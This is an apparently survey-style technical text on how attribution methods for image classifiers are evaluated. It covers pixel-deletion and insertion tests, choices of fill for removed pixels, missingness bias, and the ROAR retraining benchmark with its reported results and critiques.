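The simplest defence of fixed-model tests is that a model's responses to odd inputs are still part of its behaviour. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a network needs to know about that network, not a retrained replacement. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, dislike both kinds of test, but note that pixel deletion changes only the data, while retraining also changes the model.

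This defence is limited, because the attribution is supposed to explain the prediction on the original image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that deletion and insertion scores don't check whether an altered image goes through the same internal computation as the original. If grey dots activate different parts of the network, the curve describes how the network handles grey dots, which may have little to do with why it predicted "boxer".

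A better defence is that comparing rankings can cancel the effect of the shift. Suppose two rankings delete the same number of pixels and use the same replacement value. If unfamiliarity lowers accuracy by 20 points in both cases, the difference between them still reflects the evidence they removed. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to language models, zeroing rows of weights instead of pixels. It measures how much more damage comes from removing the rows ranked most important than from removing those ranked least important, and finds that random rankings give a gap near zero or below it. But it measures damage by perplexity, which grows exponentially with the model's average loss. A shock that adds the same amount to both losses would therefore multiply the gap instead of cancelling, so the sign of the gap is more reliable than its size.

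Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to put a limit on the shift instead of assuming that it cancels. Let $F$ be the area above the accuracy curve when the most relevant pixels go first, and $U$ the same area when the least relevant go first. Each area is the sum of an information part and an artefact part:

$$F = F_I + F_A, \qquad U = U_I + U_A$$

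We can measure only the totals. If the information part of $U$ is never negative, the artefact part $U_A$ can't exceed $U$. If the artefacts also depended only on the number of deleted pixels, $F_A$ would equal $U_A$ and so couldn't exceed $U$ either.

The two orders delete different patterns of pixels, so Brocki and Chung added a correction. They applied masks from other, randomly chosen images, shifted by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. Such a mask has no information about where the evidence lies in the new image, so the difference between the two orders should come from artefacts alone. With $s$ marking the borrowed masks, the limit is

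$$F_A \le U + F^s - U^s$$

They tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, replacing deleted pixels with heavy blur. The limits were small enough to rank the methods, and all four beat the random control. SmoothGrad did best when they deleted up to 20% of the pixels. By contrast, Hooker and colleagues had found that only SmoothGrad-Squared clearly beat random deletion after retraining.

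This is decent evidence that fixed-model rankings can be informative, but the correction misses artefacts that depend on the particular image, because a borrowed mask can't reproduce them. Brocki and Chung assume that these artefacts are unimportant. The mountain dog image suggests that they sometimes matter a great deal, since it lost most of its class score under Integrated Gradients' pixel ranking while still looking almost untouched.

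### When the shift does not cancel

When rankings are compared, the distribution shift cancels only if each ranking makes the images about equally unfamiliar, and deleting equal numbers of pixels doesn't guarantee this. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) compared random deletion with six attribution methods on VGG-16, filling the deleted pixels with zeros or random noise. In the early steps, random deletion lowered the class score faster than Grad-CAM did. Random deletion is unlikely to have been better at finding the evidence, so the faster drop probably came from making the images more unfamiliar.

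The three methods that did best were the gradient, guided backpropagation and its close relative DeConvNet. All three delete isolated pixels, as random deletion does, while the other three methods delete connected patches.

Wang and Wang then tried to separate the effect of where pixels are deleted from the effect of the pattern they form. They took the top 15,000 to 30,000 pixels of each Grad-CAM map and deleted pixels at random within that region. This lowered the score more than deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order or at random across the whole image. The advantage over Grad-CAM's order shrank as more of the region was deleted, because both orders end with the same pixels deleted.

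Scattered holes probably remove less information about the class than a solid patch, because they are easier to fill in. The extra damage they cause therefore seems to come from the network reacting to the unfamiliar pattern, although the holes may also destroy fine texture that the network uses.

This makes random deletion an unfair control for some methods. It is a reasonable comparison for the gradient, whose deleted pixels are also scattered, but it has an advantage over Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's losses to random deletion and to the gradient on a fixed model are therefore weak evidence against it.

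### Signs of a confounded score

Some warning signs are visible without retraining anything:

- Random deletion does most of the damage. At 90% deletion, Hooker and colleagues' fixed network was already at 0.5% accuracy, which left no room for a good ranking to do better.
- Accuracy also falls quickly when the least relevant pixels go first.
- Masks borrowed from other images do nearly as much damage as an image's own mask.
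- Methods with scattered maps all beat methods with smooth ones.
- An insertion curve gets most of its advantage from the first few steps. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) notes that insertion starts from an unfamiliar image, and so favours whichever method gets the model out of that state fastest.
- The order of the methods changes with the replacement value, or when the tester gives unfamiliar images less weight.

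Qiu and colleagues found such a reversal when they multiplied the class probability at each deletion step by an "inlier score", which runs from 0 for a fully grey image to 1 for the original. With ResNet-50 on the 20-class Pascal VOC dataset, RISE initially had a better (lower) deletion score than their own variant, RISE+ (0.187 against 0.212). After the weighting, RISE+ had the better score (0.083 against 0.120).

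The reversal suggests that the effect of unfamiliar inputs was large enough to decide the result, but it doesn't show that RISE+ is better. Lower scores are better, so the weighting favors any ranking that makes images unfamiliar quickly. RISE+ also has an advantage because it builds its maps with the same inlier score that the test uses.

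## Choosing what replaces a removed pixel

The model $f = 2a + b$ outputs 3 when $a = b = 1$. If the replacement value is zero, removing $a$ lowers the output by 2 and removing $b$ lowers it by 1, so $a$ counts as more important. If the tester instead replaces each feature with its dataset mean, and those means are 0.9 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, removing $a$ lowers the output by only 0.2 and removing $b$ lowers it by 0.9, so $b$ counts as more important.

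Neither answer is wrong. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, replacing feature $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i - r_i)$$

In a linear model, replacing a feature with zero removes its whole contribution to the output, while replacing it with its mean removes the part of the contribution that sets this input apart from a typical one. Integrated Gradients assigns each feature exactly the amount removed if its reference input is the replacement $r$. The deletion test on a linear model therefore gives the best possible score to the version of Integrated Gradients whose reference input matches the replacement values.

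Such a match occurs in *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), which fills deleted pixels with the same grey that its attribution methods use as their reference input. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured the advantage of a match for Shapley values in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. Shapley values average the effect of adding one part of the image over many combinations of the other parts, so computing them also requires a fill for missing parts. The test filled holes from the surrounding pixels and gave a random ranking a score of 0. Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with the same fill and 0.40 when computed with the mean colour. That is a large gap for a change of fill, although both versions beat LRP, the best of the other methods, which scored 0.35.

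### Colours, blur, noise and shuffled pixels

Filling the removed pixels with a constant colour takes almost no computation and erases their original content, unless they were already that colour. It also adds sharp edges and leaves the outline of the removed region visible.

Networks can mistake those edges for objects. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019, *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*) greyed out random regions of 200 photographs, 500 times each. About 20.5% of the resulting images were classified as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom), three of the 1,000 possible classes. They also slid a grey square across each photograph. Even when the square was outside the object's bounding box, it changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when a generative model filled the square with plausible content.

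Blur takes only slightly more computation and avoids hard edges, but it removes much less information. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred each entire photograph, the network still gave the original class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for random guessing. A deletion curve that uses this blur therefore ends far above zero.

They also cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and counted how often a classifier still named the right species:

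| What replaces the bird | Still recognised |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

They summarise their results by saying that blurred and grey birds remain three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, but this is true only of blur, since the ratio for grey is 1.5. Noise gives the lowest accuracy, but that doesn't make it the best way to remove a bird, because it may also stop the network from using the background. Open water is fair evidence for a duck, so accuracy should stay somewhat above chance once the duck is gone.

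Noise does destroy everything in the hole, at the price of repeated runs and a texture that no photograph contains.

Shuffling the pixels destroys shapes but keeps the colours, so a patch of grass stays green. A related option is to draw colours from the image's own histogram. Papers do this differently, so naming the method isn't enough to reproduce a test. *IBO* (2024), which deals with tissue images, draws a new value for every pixel, while Blücher and colleagues draw one colour for a whole patch.

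Blücher and colleagues also filled holes with pieces of other training photographs. Each piece looks natural by itself, but the network's probability for the original class fell steeply, probably because the picture now contained evidence for two different things. So a realistic fill also has to fit the rest of the picture.

### Missingness bias and dropping patches

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, gave the name missingness bias to errors caused by the fill rather than by what remains of the image. They blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When half of each image was missing, the predictions of a ResNet-50 were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image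 was missing, most of the new predictions had little relation to the original class. Filling the patches with the mean colour, random colours or noise gave similar results. Blur and very large patches reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

This can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues tested four rankings on the ResNet-50. Three were LIME maps, taken from that network, from a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, and from a different kind of network. The fourth was random. Removing inputs in any of the four orders changed the predictions at about the same rate.

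Their alternative is to remove patches without replacing them. This is possible in a vision transformer, which cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Later layers accept any number of tokens, so a tester can leave some out. This adds no artificial pixels and saves a little computation. When they repeated the four-way comparison this way on a transformer, its own LIME map did best, followed by the map from a retrained copy. The ResNet-50's map and the random ranking did little damage.

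When tokens are dropped, the network could still infer the shape of the removed region, because the remaining tokens keep their position codes. The method also suits only coarse maps. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any pixel in its patch is marked for removal. If a ranking scatters its top 10% of pixels at random, the chance that a given patch of 256 pixels contains none of them is $0.9^{256}$, or about two in a trillion, so the whole image would disappear at the first step. The tester therefore has to combine the scores within each patch first, as in other patch tests.

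Some of the transformer's advantage also comes from the network itself, since Jain and colleagues found much less bias in it than in the ResNet-50 even when they blacked out its patches. Training also affects the bias. Jain and colleagues trained their networks with only basic image alterations, such as random crops and flips. Blücher and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained on much more elaborate alterations. The second network still predicted the right class confidently when most of the image was a flat colour, because it had learned to ignore uninformative patches. Missingness bias therefore varies among convolutional networks and needs to be measured on the model being tested. Retraining or recalibrating the model can reduce severe bias, but then the test no longer concerns the original model.

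### Generative inpainting

An inpainting model fills the hole with content that fits the rest of the picture. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) was an early use of the idea for attribution, and compared three generative fills with three simple ones. The theoretical case for inpainting is that a perfect inpainter would draw from the true distribution of the missing pixels given the visible ones. Averaging an ideal classifier's output over many such fills gives exactly the probability of the class given the visible pixels:

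$$p(c \mid x_S) = \int p(c \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\, p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\, dx_{\bar S}$$

Here $x_S$ are the visible pixels and $x_{\bar S}$ the missing ones.

Blücher and colleagues compared fills by deleting patches in random order and measuring the area under the curve for the original class. A larger area means the network can still use what remains. Of the five fills they tried, a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, consistently gave the largest area. On a vision transformer, its curve closely followed the one for dropped tokens, and the activations of the remaining patches stayed about equally close to their original values in both cases. These similarities are decent evidence that diffusion fills disturb the network little. A large area alone would not be, because a fill that restored the original pixels would give an even larger one.

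Inpainting sometimes puts the deleted evidence back. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first, so the tester deletes it, but the inpainter uses the dog and the remaining snow to fill the gap with more snow. The classifier's score barely changes, so the faithful attribution does badly on the test. *Back to the Baseline*, by Picard, Boissin and colleagues, uses this example to argue that the fill should not depend on the image. It also shows that a diffusion model can reconstruct nearly the same picture from two quite different masks, one random and one structured, so both would get similar deletion scores.

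This is again the disagreement between the interventional and conditional views. An ideal inpainter would restore the boxer's red collar, because every boxer in that dataset wears one. That is correct for measuring what the missing pixels add to the visible ones, but it hides that the network relied on the collar.

Inpainters also fail when little of the image is left. Agarwal and Nguyen found that the model they used, DeepFill-v1, could replace a bird with background. When they kept the bird and removed the background, it filled the scene with stray feathers and beaks. The end of a deletion curve and the start of an insertion curve both require filling in most of the image.

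Results can depend on settings unrelated to the attribution. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, painted seals out of 44 drone photographs, and their seal detector then found nothing in 36 of them. But when they prompted the inpainter for boats instead, 24 of the 44 edits contained no boat. In some cases, two similar-looking edits led to opposite results. They report that the outcome depends on the random seed, the generator's settings and the exact edges of the mask.

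Filling removed pixels with a generative model is also slow. A test of ten attribution methods on 1,000 images, with 100 steps per image, needs a million fills. At the 0.2 seconds per image that Agarwal and Nguyen report for DeepFill-v1, this takes about 56 hours on one GPU. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite a figure of five days for generating 50,000 images with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. At that rate, the test would take 100 days. Faster generators have since become available, but filling with a constant colour will always take less computation.

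### Eleven replacement rules

Picard and colleagues made the largest comparison of replacement rules in *Back to the Baseline*. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 rules: zero, the dataset's mean and median colours, the image's own mean colour, a random colour, two kinds of noise, two kinds of shuffling, and two rules that scramble the image's frequencies. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly from rule to rule. The ranking was just as unstable on a vision transformer tested with nine rules.

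They explain the problem with two propositions about linear models. In the first, removed features are set to zero. Deleting feature $i$ then lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so removing the features with the largest $w_i x_i$ first gives the smallest area under the deletion curve. Several methods produce that order on a linear model, including Integrated Gradients with a black reference input, RISE, and the gradient multiplied by the input.

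The second proposition adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. The noise averages ½, so the expected output changes by $+w_i/2$, whatever the value of $x_i$. Noise on a feature with a positive weight therefore raises the output, and removing the largest weights first gives the highest deletion area. Picard and colleagues get the sign wrong and conclude that this order gives the lowest area, which would make the plain gradient and SmoothGrad optimal. In the opening example, perturbing $a$ first takes the expected output from 3 to 4 to 4.5, while perturbing $b$ first takes it from 3 to 3.5 to 4.5. The gradient ranks $a$ first, so it gets the higher area, which is the worse score.

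Their main point still holds after the correction, since the best order now depends on the weights alone instead of on $w_i x_i$. But the noise rules in their experiments replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. Replacing pixel $i$ with noise between 0 and 1 lowers a linear model's expected output by $w_i(x_i - ½)$, the same amount as filling it with mid-grey.

Insertion looks much more reliable because its ranking of the methods stayed fairly stable across the rules on the ResNet-50, though less so on the transformer. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. They measured each image's unfamiliarity as the distance between its internal activations and those of the nearest training image. They found that 80% of insertion's score comes from out-of-distribution images, whereas 80% of deletion's comes from images that are not. The stable ranking may therefore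 mostly reflect how quickly each method makes the unfamiliar starting image familiar.

The figure for deletion is less reassuring than it seems, because a deletion curve is highest at the start, when the photograph is nearly intact. Most of the area under it therefore has to come from familiar images, but the differences between methods could still arise later, after more pixels have been removed.

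### An image with nothing in it for the network

Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove information, which they measure by how far the logits fall, while keeping the image familiar to the network. None of the usual rules did both. The more information a rule removed, the more unfamiliar it made the images. They also gave the ResNet-50 images made only of fill, and for most of the rules the network confidently predicted a class, even when the image would look empty to a person.

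Their solution is to compute a replacement image for each network. An image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude and a phase. They fix the magnitudes at the dataset's average and search for the phases $\varphi$ that bring the activations $h$ of the last hidden layer as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \lVert h(x_\varphi)\rVert^2$$

If the search succeeds, only the constant terms of the final layer affect the output. The image only has to be computed once per network, but computing it requires access to the network's internals, and the result looks very different from one network to the next.

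This removed more information than the ordinary rules while staying closer to the training data. Picard and colleagues did not test whether it makes the rankings more stable or more accurate, which a tester needs to know. The activations are also close to zero only for the complete image. A deletion test pastes pieces of that image into a photograph, where they can create new edges and patterns.

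### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues tried to make the choice of fill matter less. They ranked six attribution methods and a random control on 100 images, using 40 set-ups that combined five fills, four patch sizes and two networks. Removing the most relevant patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. A researcher could therefore have argued for almost any method by choosing a suitable set-up.

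Part of the instability comes from the random control. Let $R$ be the area under its curve, and let $M$ and $L$ be a method's areas for most relevant first and least relevant first. A good method has a low $M$ and a high $L$. If the output runs between 0 and 1, a method can beat the random control by at most $R$ in the first order and at most $1 - R$ in the second. With a harsh fill, $R$ might be 0.2, which leaves little room for methods to differ when the most relevant patches go first. With a gentle fill, there is little room in the other order. Their symmetric relevance gain adds the two improvements, and $R$ cancels:

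$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

The combined score is the gap between the two removal orders, which Kakati and Puhan also report. Under the same 40 set-ups, it gave only seven rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The variance of LRP's score across the set-ups fell from 0.011 or more to 0.0005. Because the combined score varies so little, Blücher and colleagues conclude that testers can use a fill that takes little compute instead of a diffusion model.

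Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 10 replacement rules and 12 attribution methods, and found that the ranking still depended on the rule. They think the earlier result was too optimistic because its fills did not remove enough information. That may be right, but their version was also harder to pass, because 12 methods form 66 pairs that can swap places, compared with 15 pairs for the six methods in the earlier test. They also define their scores on logits, so the limits of $R$ and $1 - R$ no longer hold.

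The gain removes one source of disagreement, the level of the random control. It can't remove damage that depends on where the removed pixels are in a ranking's image, such as the extra harm from scattered pixels, and it can't reconcile rules that define importance differently. In the opening example, the gain for the order $a$, $b$ is positive under zeros and negative under means, and both results are correct.

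### What to choose

For a vision transformer and a patch-level attribution map, dropping tokens is the best choice. Convolutional networks have no equally good option. The mean colour is a sensible first fill because it is easy to compute and reproduce, and a second fill should use the surrounding pixels, for instance through noisy linear imputation. Inpainting is worth the computation mainly when the network is unlikely to rely on the background. Blur suits small holes better than large ones because it leaves so much of the original content in place.

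Two checks take almost no work. One is to give the network an image made only of the fill and see whether it confidently predicts a class. The other is to plot the random control for each fill and check that it leaves room to compare methods. It also helps to avoid a fill that matches the reference input of one of the methods being compared, or at least to add a second fill that doesn't.

Testers should report results for several replacement rules because the choice of rule can determine which method scores best. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) compared the plain gradient with LRP on handwritten digits, using a score where lower is better. The gradient scored 20.2 and LRP 25.2 when removed pixels were replaced with noise, but with blur LRP did better, scoring 19.3 against 23.0. On chest X-rays, they could make any of three methods come first by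 adjusting the replacement rule, the number of pixels removed per step and the scaling of the scores. They suggest averaging each method's rank over all reasonable settings, which makes it harder to pick a favourable setting but multiplies the computation. Someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable, preferably before seeing any results.

An average rank can also hide the most useful information, which is whether the order of the methods changes with the fill. If one method beats another with a flat colour, with noise and with a fill based on the neighbouring pixels, the result probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one fill. If the order reverses between zeros and means, as it does for $a$ and $b$, the tester has to decide which kind of importance the attribution was supposed to measure.

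## Removing and retraining: the ROAR procedure and its results

The original network has probably never seen images like those produced by deleting pixels, whatever replaces them. ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, avoids this problem by training a new network on images that already contain the deletions. In *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, the workshop version of their benchmark paper, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue that a grey pixel is only uninformative to a network that has learned to ignore it. A network can learn this from images with grey pixels in every class, but not from ordinary photographs alone. The argument applies to the colour of the replaced pixels but not to their positions, which still depend on the image.

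### How to run it

To test one attribution method on one dataset, follow these steps:

1. Train a network on the original images. Hooker and colleagues used a ResNet-50.
2. Crop and resize every training and test image with the standard steps for test images, so that each image has one fixed set of pixels to rank.
3. Compute the attribution of every pixel in every image, training and test, for the logit of the class that the network predicts.
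4. Rank the pixels within each image and replace the top 10% with the mean of each colour channel. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
5. For each copy, train a new network from random starting weights, with the same training settings as before.
6. Measure the new network's accuracy on test images with the same share of pixels replaced.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 five times and average the accuracies.
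8. Run steps 4 to 7 again with two controls, a random ranking and the Sobel edge filter.

For the dog-and-cat photograph, step 4 turns 5,018 pixels grey at the 10% ratio. It does the same to more than a million other photographs, each with its own mask, before the new network starts training. Low accuracy after retraining is evidence in favour of the attribution method.

The five repeats show how much the result varies with the new network's starting weights, but not how much it depends on the original network, because all the attributions for a dataset come from one stored network. One reviewer of the conference paper by Hooker and colleagues suggested training two networks from different random starts and checking whether an attribution method picks the same pixels in both.

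The repeats also share one test set. Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, has only 2,443 test images, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about one percentage point from the choice of images. Part of this error cancels when two methods are tested on the same images, but small differences on Birdsnap may still reflect which images were chosen.

### What it costs

Hooker and colleagues report testing 18 rankings. The ones they describe are the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a squared version of each, three noise-averaged versions of each (SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad), and the two controls, which makes 17. For every ranking and ratio they made one dataset without the top pixels and another with only the top pixels:

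$$18 \text{ rankings} \times 5 \text{ ratios} \times 2 \text{ versions} \times 3 \text{ datasets} = 540 \text{ altered datasets}$$

ResNet-50 was trained five times on each, for a total of 2,700 trainings. A third of these were on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. Each ImageNet training took 32,000 steps and each of the others took 20,000, for a total of 64.8 million steps across all trainings.

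The attributions also take a lot of compute, because the test needs one for every training image. Hooker and colleagues used 25 gradient calls for Integrated Gradients and 15 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. Combining the two takes 375 gradient calls per image, or about 500 million for ImageNet. The tester computes the attributions only once per method, because all five ratios use the same ranking.

Adding one new method to an existing ROAR comparison on one dataset requires training the network 25 times. A deletion test on 1,000 images with 100 steps each runs the network 100,000 times, fewer than a tenth of the runs in one pass through ImageNet's training images. Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but note that researchers have applied it at small scale because it requires so much computation.

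### Accuracy with 90% of the pixels gone

Hooker and colleagues used Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, as well as ImageNet and Birdsnap. The table gives the average accuracy of the new networks, in per cent, after the top 90% of pixels were removed. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method. The last three rows show results for the noise-averaging methods applied to the plain gradient.

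| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 70.10 | 83.14 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
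| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than both controls on all three datasets, although neither control uses the network. On Food-101, a new network lost only 1.4 percentage points of accuracy when the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest were removed, but 16 points when the same number were removed at random. It is unlikely that the pixels SmoothGrad ranked highest simply don't matter, and later researchers have looked for the cause of the small loss in what the new network can learn from the mask.

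SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random, but their advantage is largest at high removal ratios. SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients won by a wide margin with 90% of the pixels removed. With 10% removed on Food-101, it lowered accuracy to 79.29%, compared with 80.66% for random deletion, while ordinary SmoothGrad on guided backpropagation did better than either, at 78.35%.

The best method also depends on the dataset. SmoothGrad-Squared worked best with the plain gradient on ImageNet and Food-101, but with guided backpropagation on Birdsnap, where it lowered accuracy to 5.21%. VarGrad's results were usually very close to SmoothGrad-Squared's. The main exception was the gradient version on Food-101, where accuracy after 70% removal was 52.05% with VarGrad and 38.88% with SmoothGrad-Squared.

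Hooker and colleagues describe some of these results too strongly. They write that the three basic methods do consistently worse than random at every ratio, but guided backpropagation beats random at 10% removal on all three datasets:

| 10% removed | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 80.66 | 60.11 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 80.06 | 58.47 |

These differences are small but all in the same direction, and 10% is the ratio closest to how people use a heatmap, since they look at its brightest spots. Guided backpropagation also beats the Sobel filter at 10% and 50% on all three datasets, although Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods do no better than the filter at any ratio.

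According to the ROAR paper, SmoothGrad takes 15 times as much computation as a single map and is no more accurate, and sometimes less. This holds for the gradient and Integrated Gradients, where averaging made the score worse in 25 of 30 settings, but not for guided backpropagation, where averaging improved the score at every removal ratio on every dataset. On Birdsnap at 90% removal, for example, averaging improved the score by lowering the retrained model's accuracy from 59.76% to 47.71%, though this was still well above the 38.12% for random deletion.

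### Squaring and averaging

Hooker and colleagues also squared the scores without averaging over noisy copies, to test whether squaring alone explained SmoothGrad-Squared's improvement. All three basic methods then did slightly better than random. Guided backpropagation improved the most, with accuracy at 90% removal falling by a further 8.43 percentage points.

For the gradient on ImageNet at 90% removal, the four combinations look like this:

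| | One gradient | Average over 15 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 66.75% | 70.10% |
| Squared | slightly below 63.53% | 11.09% |

Neither change helps much without the other. Squaring, like taking absolute values, removes the sign of a score, so Hooker and colleagues conclude that the size of a score may matter more than its sign. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) reports a similar gain from taking absolute values, with accuracy 6% lower than for random removal when 90% of the features are removed.

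A simple model of noisy gradients shows why averaging helps so much after squaring. Suppose the gradients at pixels A and B vary independently from one noisy copy to the next, both following normal distributions centred on zero, but with half as much spread at B. A single signed gradient then ranks A above B half the time. Averaging 15 signed gradients doesn't change this, because both averages are still centred on zero.

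A single squared gradient is a little more useful. It ranks A first with probability

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(2) \approx 0.70$$

The average of 15 squared gradients ranks A first more than 99% of the time. So squaring reveals the difference between the two pixels, and averaging makes the ranking reliable. This would explain why SmoothGrad-Squared ranks pixels consistently, but not why removing pixels with highly variable gradients lowers a newly trained network's accuracy so much.

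### Redundancy, ignored features and a new model

The random control's 63.53% accuracy on ImageNet shows how redundant the pixels in photographs are. Hooker and colleagues therefore warn that high accuracy after removal does not prove that the removed pixels were unimportant.

The version submitted to NeurIPS also included a warning about models trained with L1 regularisation, which two of the three reviewers found unclear. L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of a model's weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. This makes the collar-and-muzzle problem more likely, because a model with two equally informative features may use only one of them.

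A reviewer illustrated the same problem using a version of the handwritten-digit dataset in which a patch in the corner reveals the class. If the original network uses only the patch, a faithful attribution would score worse than one that wrongly highlights the digit as well.

The same reviewer asked for a clearer statement of what ROAR measures, since it doesn't test the original model. This limitation matters less when accuracy drops sharply, but even then ROAR gives only indirect evidence about the original model.

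Two reviewers also wanted a coarse method such as Grad-CAM in the comparison. All the basic methods that Hooker and colleagues tested produce fine-grained maps, and one reviewer suspected that ROAR might favour one "style" of map over another. The conference accepted the paper after a discussion that the meta-review describes as extensive and controversial.

### Grad-CAM on small images

Later researchers did test Grad-CAM, mostly on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, compared eight methods on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap. Testing each method at five ratios with three repeats took 120 trainings per dataset, so they left out ImageNet.

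Grad-CAM did far better than the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation on both datasets. Khakzar and colleagues proposed two methods, and only one of them beat Grad-CAM. Both methods switch off the neurons that contribute little to a prediction and then compute gradients in the smaller network. The better method computes them at a middle layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image, as Grad-CAM does. The other computes them for individual pixels, which gives a grainier map. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that grainy maps leave parts of the object visible between the deleted pixels, so the retrained network can still recognise it.

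Khakzar and colleagues also used ROAR to study adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that change a network's output as much as possible. Deleting the pixels highlighted by the original network's perturbations barely hurt a new network trained without them, and they concluded that the pixels were unimportant to the model. But the original network responds strongly to changes in those pixels, so the experiment shows only that a new network can do without them.

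Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, found a similar split between methods on CIFAR-10. With Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values), accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. The best methods were Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, which searches for a smooth mask that preserves the prediction. This paper and the 2019 one have three authors in common, so their results aren't fully independent.

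Zhang and colleagues' own method, InputIBA, scored slightly below Grad-CAM. They suspected this was because its maps were less smooth, and blurring them removed the difference. Blurring adds no information about the network. It may average out some noise in the attributions, but the simpler explanation is that smooth maps score better on ROAR. If so, Grad-CAM's success on this test is weak evidence that it is more faithful than Integrated Gradients.

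### Comparing the top with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, changed the comparison. They wanted to know whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones, and a comparison with random pixels doesn't answer that directly. Their test, DiffROAR, trains one network on only the top $k$ per cent of each image's pixels and another on only the bottom $k$ per cent:

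$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{acc}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the ranking is backwards. Using this score can change the conclusion about a method. On ImageNet, the gradient map that did worse than random deletion in the 2018 experiment would score about +0.9 points at $k = 10\%$, slightly better than random.

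Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by gradient size on four image datasets and averaged five runs per setting. For ordinary networks, the results were mixed. The score was positive for a small network on photographs of house numbers, but in other cases the gradients clearly failed the test. For networks trained on images altered to fool them (adversarial training), the gradients passed fairly consistently.

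Shah and colleagues consider the lack of a known right answer a key shortcoming of ROAR, so they also built a dataset where the right answer is known. Each image consists of two blocks, one with a handwritten digit and the other with a pattern that is the same for every class. The digit can be in the top or bottom block. Gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. They attribute the error to the other images in the dataset, because the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in others. This is much better evidence against the gradient than a low ROAR score, at least for data of this kind.

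### ROAR in 2026

Researchers still use ROAR to support new attribution methods. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, applied it to two tables of personal data, one used to predict income and the other credit card default. Katakam averaged the attributions over all training rows and removed the same columns from every row. This tests a single ranking for the whole dataset, whereas ROAR on images uses a separate mask for each image.

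The five methods were almost tied. On the income data, the areas under their accuracy curves ranged from 0.3940 to 0.4005 for removal ratios from 0% to 50%, which means average accuracies between 78.8% and 80.1%. Katakam concludes that all five methods identify comparably important features. But the results include no random control, so all five could also be poor at identifying important features.

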